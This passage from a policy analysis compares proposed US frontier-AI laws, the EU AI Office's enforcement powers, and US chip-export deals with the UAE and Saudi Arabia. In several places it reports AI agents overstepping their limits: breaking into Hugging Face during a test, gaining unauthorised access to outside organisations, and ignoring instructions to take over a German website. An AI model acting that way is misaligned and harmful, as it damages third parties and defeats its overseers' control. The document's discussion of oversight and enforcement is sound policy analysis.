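California responded differently, suing OpenAI on 16 November and alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it starts after the damage has been done.

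All the federal designs cover some internal activity, but some cover it better than others. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But a company counts as large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue over three years and $1 billion in AI spending. A laboratory that spent billions on research and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework, audit and quarterly summary requirements, even though it could hold some of the most powerful unreleased models. ARI's test would cover such a laboratory because it uses spending and compute but not revenue.

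ARI also asks for detailed quarterly filings on how far AI systems are automating a developer's research. The filings would include the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examines. A developer would have to report any major change within four business days. ARI modeled this on how listed companies report to the SEC. The government could use these filings to spot when AI starts to advance faster than its rules. Outsiders can also audit computing records more easily than a company's estimate of hours saved.

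### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Filings and audits still depend largely on what a company writes down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed closer monitoring, in which outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic voluntarily committed to this and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wants the law to require it of every frontier company.

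An embedded evaluator could follow a training run as it happened, ask engineers why they had relaxed a safeguard, and see near misses that never reached a formal report. ARI explains that inspecting a company and testing its models work best together, because a test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and an inspection can show that the developer never ran the test. At OpenAI in July, an evaluator with access to the test environment might have noticed that the agents could communicate. This is far from certain, because OpenAI's own staff had that access too, but an outsider has less reason to assume that a colleague has already checked.

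David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argues that access is worth little without penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he disputes Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring to bank supervision. Bank supervisors have an effect, he writes, because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 supports Karpf's objection, and suggests that even the power to impose penalties is not enough if supervisors don't use it. The bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make it fix its problems. Amodei's November outline partly answers the objection because it combines embedded evaluators with a government power to block training. ARI would place a standing government team at each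 developer, like the Federal Reserve's supervisory teams at the largest banks, and let the regulator impose penalties.

People who work inside a company for years can also adopt its point of view. ARI would rotate both government and private examiners and restrict their moves into jobs at the companies they examine. The drawback of rotation is that a new examiner needs time to understand a laboratory's systems.

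Evaluators also need to be able to report their findings. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment, and a voluntary evaluator has little recourse against such redactions. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact the public version of a verifier's report, but the Under Secretary and the attorney general could demand the full text.

### Who could stop a model

OpenAI's blueprint gives nobody outside the company this power. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would protect companies from an endless review, but it would also make the mandatory test optional in practice whenever Congress underfunded CAISI.

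Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The process has several steps:

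1. The secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it on fresh findings.

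Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would have given officials better options in the dispute over Fable. An order could apply to particular users or uses, or only while a specified safeguard is missing, and it must describe any fix that would solve the problem. The secretary would also have to publish final orders. But a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary made it final. The Fable shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without a judge considering the evidence.

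Under ARI's version, a judge would be involved much sooner. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force for a limited time while the court decided. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, so under this rule the government would have had to go to court by Monday evening, and on the public evidence it might well have lost.

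A judge with only a few days to decide may defer to officials who claim to have classified information. Even so, having to present a case within three days would discourage officials from acting on a rival company's unverified report.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency process the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any attempt to use another law. The June directive makes this protection especially relevant. Officials might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter relied on rules about military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same without mentioning catastrophic risk.

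Amodei would let the government block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, though legislators would still have to decide what "unacceptable" means. This is a lower bar than requiring an imminent catastrophe, and the difference would matter most for training, where the danger may be months away. Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

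### Revising the rules

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it, even though the review required every two years would have to account for better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. If dangerous models became possible with 10²⁵ FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. ARI would let the regulator adjust the threshold in either direction and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

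The two proposals are closer on safety standards. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. ARI also wants regular reviews, and would require that new standards never expose the public to more risk than the previous ones allowed. A technical requirement could still be relaxed if better methods made it unnecessary. ARI also wants the entire law to expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. This would force a thorough review but might let a strong law lapse during a political deadlock.

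Amodei proposes slowing AI down so that safety work and regulation can keep up. One of the five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities without human involvement. Amodei suggests that one way to do this may be to make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Another principle would have Congress moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Neither ARI nor the FRONTIER Act includes a general speed limit. One would be difficult to write because a regulator would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.

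### The dispute over state law

Supporters of regulation have disagreed most over whether a federal law should replace state rules or add to them. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws that don't single out developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and help enforce the federal rules.

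The bill's ban on state rules would probably displace the core of SB 53, though a lawyer could argue that a law already in force imposes no "new" obligation. A more practical problem is that the ban has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have six months to set up its system for receiving incident reports. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce its own law. Congress could easily avoid this gap by keeping state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

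Supporters of a single national law say that overlapping rules waste effort. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters praises the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patch[work]". OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* adds that testing frontier models takes expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. This strongly supports federal testing but gives little reason to cancel SB 53, which involves no state testing.

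Many Democrats dislike the trade. The bill grew out of one part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reports that this idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill specifies more precisely which areas states could not regulate, but its ban has no end date.

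ARI proposes a compromise in which a company that met a federal requirement would also satisfy any state requirement on the same conduct that was no stricter. Tougher state rules would still apply. Companies might face several sets of tougher rules, but they would not have to file the same information repeatedly, and a weak federal regulator would not leave the public with less protection than before. This seems the better arrangement, at least until a federal regulator has shown that it works.

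Anthropic's position has been less clear. Quartz (2026) reports that in June the company wanted state rules to remain unless Congress matched the rigour of Anthropic's own proposals. In October a draft bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, because legislators tend to treat a company's draft as its actual request.

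### Capture, small firms and expert staff

Two of the four designs come from companies that the regulator would oversee. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts the plan for somewhat different reasons, granting that Amodei's concern may be genuine but noting that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. A limit on the pace of progress could protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect.

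Amodei also says that self-regulation by large technology companies shouldn't be trusted as a complete solution, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. A self-interested sponsor can still propose a good rule, so a proposal's details deserve more attention than its sponsor's motive. The worrying detail in the FRONTIER Act is that developers hire their own verifiers. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe models, but the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. ARI proposes passing fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, and reducing legal protection as verifiers took on more of the work.

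The cost to smaller firms looks manageable for now because few of them will reach the threshold. At the middle rate used earlier for H100 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs about $139 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour. ARI's second test has a weakness, though, because as computing gets cheaper, a company could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP for less than $100 million and escape regulation.

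Lawfare notes that startups still dispute that revenue thresholds spare them from higher compliance costs. They have some reason to worry about the FRONTIER Act, which counts the original training as well as later changes toward a model's compute. A startup that slightly modified a very large open-weight model could arguably become a "frontier developer" and have to publish model reports and report incidents. It would not need an audit, but Congress should clarify whether the Act covers it.

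The shortage of expert staff may be the hardest objection to answer. CAISI's 2026 budget would not support permanent teams inside even a few companies. OpenAI proposes giving CAISI the flexible hiring powers that the government used for its semiconductor programme, creating temporary posts for industry researchers, and delaying mandatory testing until CAISI is ready. ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory. It expects the government to be able to keep enough deep expertise but perhaps not enough people to examine every developer continuously, so it would bring in private verifiers.

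The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers from the start, at least for the largest companies, but ARI says no healthy market for them exists today. The bill's timetable reflects this, since the duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If no suitable firm applied for a license, the most important check on the largest developers would never start. A law that let government examiners do the work in the meantime would be safer, though Congress would have to pay for them.

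### The bill's prospects

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. Any bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. The OpenAI, ARI and Amodei designs have no bill numbers and would need a member of Congress to introduce them.

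Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that President Trump would probably veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. A veto-proof bill would need two thirds of each chamber, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, who are evenly split between the parties, have some influence over the next version, including how much state law it overrides.

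## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission in Brussels, already holds many of the powers that Congress is debating. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Its officials can demand documents and test a model with access to its internals, and the Commission can take a model off the European market or fine its developer. The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers.

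The EU's lawmakers originally intended the AI Act to cover AI applications, and added the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

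An amending law took effect a week before that date. It postponed the rules for high-risk applications, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute. It did not change the articles that classify the most powerful models, set their developers' duties and allow fines.

### One model's path through the Act

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

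Take the model from the earlier worked example, which needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and trains on 100,000 H100 chips at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It passes the European threshold early in the run:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 2.9 days

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. A company planning a training run twelve times the size of the threshold knows in advance that its model will pass, so if it settles its plans more than two weeks before training starts, the notice is due before then. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted similar timing for Britain's voluntary reports, but the European notice can contain much less. The developer only has to show that the model meets the condition, and need not disclose where the chips are or what its safety tests found.

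The developer may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require it to base that argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Few leading developers are likely to try, since they would have to persuade a regulator that their model's capabilities are limited while marketing it to customers as highly capable.

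Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* summarises the extra duties in Article 55. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave (adversarial testing), protect it against intruders, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A voluntary code of practice, drafted in 2025 by outside experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, fills in the details. Bertuzzi reports that most leading Western developers signed it, except Meta. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess. They also accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours.

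Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance some other way, but it still has the same legal duties. The July amendments removed the Commission's option of giving the code general validity across the EU, so the code remains voluntary.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Bengio, advises the Office. The Commission announced their appointment on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead the Commission to evaluate the model or designate it as a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* adds that a third of the members can authorise a request for information. People outside the Commission can therefore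 start an inquiry that officials might prefer to avoid, although officials still decide what to do next.

### What the Office can do

The Office normally starts by requesting documents. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can skip that step to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

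*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, sets out what an evaluation can involve. Officials may ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while they use it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logging of what they do, which should keep the developer from learning the test questions. No Western government appears to have broader legal rights of access to frontier models. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access, but permanently instead of for a particular evaluation.

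If an evaluation raises serious concern, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can face a fine. A recall would work well against a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not against an open-weight model.

The July regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the developer has broken the law, even before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation sets no expiry date for such an order, whereas the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan both would. A developer might challenge the interim power because the regulation rests on two articles of the AI Act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for fining procedures.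 It is debatable whether those articles also cover an emergency ban.

### How large a fine could be

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than €15 million. A startup with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of a year's revenue.

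These are maximum amounts, and before fining a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The choice of year matters a lot for fast-growing companies. In EU competition law, the preceding year is the one before the decision. If the same reading applies here, a company whose turnover rose from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year would face a maximum fine of $300 million if the decision came just before the year ended, and $1.5 billion if it came just after. A growing developer could therefore face a larger fine if the investigation is slow.

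Enforcement may well be slow. Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has no deadline for its decision beyond a five-year limitation period, which restarts with each formal step and can extend to ten years.

### The first cases

Incidents over the summer gave the Office its first work within weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In an incident more clearly connected to Europe, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September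 that OpenAI had sent an incident report.

Four days later Regnier took a harder line. "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," he told reporters, adding that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

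Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told the scientific panel that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission had called that meeting specially to discuss losses of control, among other things. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

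Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials had asked for more detail about the breaches and about whether they affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

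### Whether the Act covers a laboratory test

Some lawyers believe the Commission has no case because the agents escaped during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If an unreleased model falls outside the definition, its developer has no systemic-risk duties to breach, even if a test goes badly.

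The AI Act's research exemption has a sensible purpose, since a laboratory should be able to try an idea without first preparing documents for regulators, but its limits are less clear than they look. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's exceptions for research often don't fit the way AI researchers work, and that some research therefore remains covered.

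According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission's likely answer is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this view. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before training has finished, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory explanation, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital only helps judges interpret an article and cannot override it, and the same recital repeats the research exclusion.

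The last sentence of Article 2(8) brings testing "in real world conditions" back under the Act, which could cover this case because Hugging Face's servers were real. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, discusses how developers might exploit the boundary, for instance by adding live data to a simulated environment. The argument for applying Article 2(8)'s last sentence here seems weaker than the one about risk assessment, because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to hack another company.

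Much depends on whether the models were already for sale in the EU at the time. The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it gives little protection to a company testing a model it has already released. For an unreleased model, the Commission would need judges to accept a broad reading of "development" in Article 55, which is reasonable but untested in court. If the companies won, the Office could do little about dangerous internal tests until release, leaving much the same gap in oversight as the American reviews do. The Commission could avoid the dispute if the companies' answers to its October questions were misleading, because that would be an offence in itself.

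### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and it can also add benchmarks as a further test. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the EU's can be either raised or lowered.

Under Article 97, the Commission sends the new rule to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block it within three months and can extend that period by another three. A change takes three to six months after adoption, or less if both institutions say early that they will not object. Drafting and consultation come first, so a year in total is a realistic guess. Two training runs like the one in the example could finish within the initial three-month objection period.

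The two reasons for changing the threshold can also conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cheaper hardware lets more companies pass it, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is still to single out the most advanced models. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at tens of millions of euros. At the H100 speed and $2 hourly rent used earlier, renting the chips for such a run now costs about $14 million. By July 2026 the threshold had not changed, and it was a tenth of the American thresholds.

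Designating a single model is a quicker remedy. If a developer built a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission could add it to the systemic-risk category based on other criteria, such as its number of users, without waiting for Parliament. The developer could ask for a reassessment only after six months. This works well for one unexpected model but would become laborious if small, capable models were common. Officials also have to learn that a model exists before they can designate it.

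### Staff and access

The Office's staff looks small for its powers. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot compel developers to do anything, has more than twice as many technical staff.

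The July amendments require the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so they guarantee no particular sum. The Commission plans to cover some of the shortfall with outside specialists. Before appointing one, it has to consider any contract the specialist has had with a developer in the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but few organisations can test a frontier model well, and many of those have worked with developers.

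With so few people, the Office must choose its targets, and Europeans disagree about which matter most. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover fundamental rights as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hopes the Office will avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms. Agents that break into real companies do not seem like a niche concern, but two large investigations could occupy much of a unit of about 40.

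The US government may be a bigger obstacle than staffing. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it has with the EU's rules for digital markets. American law could also stop the Office from getting access. Lutnick's June directive required Anthropic to get a licence before providing two models to any foreign person, which includes European officials. If the Office had demanded the weights of Mythos 5 that month with the powers it has now, Anthropic would have needed the Commerce Department's permission to comply, and could have faced a European fine for refusing.

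## Chip sales to the Gulf states on security conditions

The European Commission can demand access to a model because its developer wants European customers. The United States has comparable leverage over AI projects abroad because most of them need chips that American companies design. Since May 2025 it has used this leverage with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which have the money, land and energy for very large data centres. Both have offered to protect the chips from diversion to China and to invest heavily in the United States.

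### From a worldwide rule to separate deals

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to much of the Middle East, partly because Chinese buyers might obtain chips there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were each capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips over three years. American cloud companies with special approval could build beyond the cap, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries.

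The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply and as the president began a tour of the Gulf. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) favoured partnerships over caps because heavy restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers. But Egan also wanted safeguards to stop either Gulf state from overtaking the United States in computing power, and frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies.

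By December 2026, a patchwork of rules had replaced the diffusion rule. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a July 2026 rule, explains that the regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces it only for certain groups of countries and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports that the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers these companies. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

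Policy towards China itself loosened for a time. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider sales of some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Officials can change many of these rules by issuing new guidance, which lets them respond quickly but leaves buyers unsure of next year's supply.

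### What the Gulf states were promised

The UAE agreement centres on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which could run roughly three million H100 chips with their cooling. According to the governments' announcements in May 2025, the UAE would tighten its own rules against chip diversion and build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

Egan puts the planned supply to the UAE at 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That figure appeared in press reports, which added that a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. The Saudi package consisted of separate company deals worth over $80 billion. In its first sale there, Nvidia was to supply 18,000 chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Negotiators were still working on the security terms when Egan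 wrote in July 2025.

The first licences took months. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved some sales to American companies in the UAE after the Emiratis produced plans for matching investments. Microsoft disclosed that its licences for the UAE covered the equivalent of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In November 2025 the department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of the two local companies, G42 and Humain. That was about a third of G42's reported yearly share. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish.

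| | Published by a government | Reported or disclosed by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | 500,000 chips a year for the UAE |
| Security and reporting | Required of G42 and Humain, without details | A 2024 assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42, backed by both governments |
| Customer checks | No detailed terms | Part of the Microsoft and G42 agreement |
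| Chinese use | A UAE promise to prevent diversion | Microsoft's first UAE licence reportedly barred staff of Chinese organisations from the site |
| Investment in the United States | Data centres matching those in the UAE | First licences reportedly waited for investment plans |

The published terms are most specific about money and numbers. The security terms may be vaguer partly to keep details from smugglers, which is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't tell whether G42 or Humain has broken a condition.

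### Supply without licences in the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the bureau stopped requiring licences for a list of approved buyers in the UAE. According to the Federal Register, the list includes the UAE's government agencies and armed forces, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else still needs a licence, including other Emirati state-owned companies, as the law firm Steptoe warns exporters in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

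A company can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. They consider the company's record and ability to comply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes this as an entity-specific framework. Approval covers a company's future purchases without fixing the number of chips, so officials no longer have to judge each sale.

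The rule does not require approved buyers to report their customers or admit inspectors. Earlier agreements may still require both, but neither government has published the terms. General export rules against weapons and military intelligence uses continue to apply.

G42 and Core42's approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts. To keep it, they must either become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The bureau does not explain how an Abu Dhabi company would qualify as one. Moving its legal home to the United States might give American courts more power over G42, but it would not show who uses the chips.

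Saudi Arabia, by contrast, remained in a group of countries for which the bureau enforces the licence requirement, so Humain still needed individual approvals.

### Supply as the penalty

A chip agreement is enforceable because the seller's government approves the sales in instalments. The buyer plans a data centre that will take years to fill, receives approval for part of the supply, and has to comply with the agreement to get the rest. Officials can punish a violation by refusing the next licence or removing a company from the approved list, without having to win a court case in Abu Dhabi.

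Withholding chips becomes a weaker penalty as deliveries continue. If a buyer expects an equal batch every year, withholding the second batch leaves it with half the chips it planned to have by then, while withholding the fifth leaves it with four fifths. Newer chips are faster, so losing them hurts more than this count implies, and installed machines also need spare parts and software. But the US government can't recall working chips from a foreign data centre, and a buyer that wanted to break its promises would do best to wait until it had enough chips.

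American ownership gives the US government another form of control. If press accounts are right, most of the chips going to the UAE will belong to American companies such as Microsoft. The government can order those companies to refuse a customer wherever the servers are, but it has much less power over machines that G42 owns.

The seller also has reasons not to use the penalty. Nvidia loses revenue from every blocked sale, and the administration wants the matching investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the July rule as a reward for military help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the rule to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's strategy towards Iran. If the chips are partly a reward for help in a war, officials will hesitate to stop shipments because a security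 report is late.

There is also a more personal conflict of interest. In the July rule, the bureau promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. This does not prove that the investment bought better treatment, but promising a favourable review in advance weakens the threat of refusal.

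### Checking where the chips are

The most direct way to locate chips is to inspect them in person. Inspectors compare the serial numbers in the racks with the seller's shipping records and look for signs that someone has moved or replaced equipment. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE. However, visits are slow and depend on what the owner will show. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let the inspectors see some of its equipment, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

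Software can check many more chips between visits. Nvidia's system, Fleet Intelligence, uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay sets a limit on distance because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. A message has to go out and come back, so the calculation is:

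maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

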